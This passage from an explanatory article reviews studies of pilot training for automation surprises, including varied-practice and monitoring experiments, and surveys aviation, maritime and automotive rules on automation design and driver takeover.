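Complicated automation needs more training, but Woods and Sarter found that airlines were under pressure to provide less. Many taught only a basic set of modes, or taught fixed recipes because these took less time. Woods and Sarter accept that teaching the basics first can work if it gives pilots a foundation for the harder parts and the airline supports and checks their later learning. They want pilots to keep practising with the automation in varied, realistic situations throughout their careers.

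The researchers who had tested airline pilots with unexpected stalls later examined whether varied practice helps. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 20 airline pilots flew a light twin-propeller aircraft that behaved differently from the aircraft most of them flew. All practised the same kinds of engine and rudder failure in 14 short runs over about 30 minutes. Ten of the pilots knew in advance which failure was coming and repeated the same version several times. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the failures came in a mixed order and different forms.

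The pilots then faced a new combination of failures, in which the right engine lost power on take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. To land safely, they had to realise that full power on one side would roll the aircraft if they flew too slowly. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots with predictable practice lost control. When the aircraft stopped responding to the roll controls, three pilots in that group added power, which made the roll worse.

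Half an hour of practice had made a large difference, but not for every kind of surprise. In another test, the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low, a failure that neither group had practised. The pilots with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify it and the others took 136, a difference that chance could explain. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots a principle they could apply to a related problem, not a general ability to handle surprise. The groups were small, and the pilots took the test soon after practising, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. It also involved failures of the aircraft rather than automation that behaves unexpectedly.

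NASA's training dealt more directly with monitoring. It taught pilots to keep asking what they needed to know next, find the information, compare it with what they expected and tell the other pilot. In the experiment described by Billman and colleagues, 19 first officers flew two simulated flights, had an hour of individual training, and then flew two more. The captain was secretly working with the researchers and made deliberate mistakes, such as selecting the wrong mode or asking for the flaps too early.

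The average score rose from 2.80 to 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 4. Thirteen pilots improved, five did worse and one scored the same. When pilots dealt with a problem successfully, they took about 100 seconds on average, as before.

The improvement was statistically significant, but training may not explain all of it. Every pilot received the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. By the third flight, the pilots had also had two flights in which to learn that this captain needed watching. The two pairs of flights were not equally difficult, and the order made a noticeable difference:

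| Which flights came first | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The two that proved harder | 2.51 | 3.19 |
| The two that proved easier | 3.17 | 3.28 |

Pilots who did badly at first improved the most. They may have had the most to learn, but low scores also tend to rise on a second test because bad luck contributed to the first. The statistical model accounted for differences between pilots, events and flight order, but it could not separate the effect of training from the effect of practice.

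Eye tracking from the same experiment is evidence against teaching pilots a fixed order in which to look at the instruments. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues took four of the problems and compared the pilots who succeeded at each with those who failed. The successful pilots seemed to shift their attention to whichever display mattered most for the problem, while the others looked around in much the same way whatever the problem was. Few pilots failed at some of these problems, so the pattern is only suggestive.

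### What regulators require

American certification rules for large aircraft already include some of these ideas. Section 25.1302 requires equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way where this matters to the crew's work, and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Section 25.1329, on autopilots, requires displays to show the current mode, armed modes and transitions between modes. Under the same section, the autopilot must not create a potential hazard when a pilot overrides it by force, as happened at Nagoya. European rules are similar.

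These rules set goals and leave the manufacturer to find a method that the regulator will accept. They require displays to indicate transitions, but not to forecast the aircraft's path or give graded warnings as the autopilot nears its limits. Older aircraft types generally stay under the rules that applied when regulators first approved them, so a new requirement can take decades to reach most of the fleet.

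Training rules have moved towards practice with unusual situations. Since 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots to recover from full stalls and other upsets, and to fly by hand when the airspeed readings are unreliable. European rules call for crew training to cover surprise and startle. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the airline KLM, working for the European regulator EASA, developed a simple technique for managing startle and tried it with 40 pilots in a session designed to fit into regular airline training. Airlines can meet such requirements with scenarios that pilots expect, but the Delft experiment suggests that this would lose much of the benefit.

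The International Maritime Organization has been drafting a code for autonomous ships in which human factors are a core concern. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code was due for adoption in May 2026 and would not be mandatory.

For cars, United Nations regulations that apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries are more specific. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and let the driver stop watching the road. A request for the driver to take over must become more forceful within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds from the first request before it starts to bring the car to a stop. Some drivers in takeover experiments needed longer, but under this rule the car does not depend on them to avoid a crash. Regulation 171 covers systems that drivers must supervise constantly. It requires the car to monitor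 whether the driver is paying attention and to escalate its warnings if not.

The United States does not apply these regulations. Manufacturers there certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. In its investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings, NHTSA is therefore examining whether the system is defective, not whether it gave drivers a legally required number of seconds to respond.
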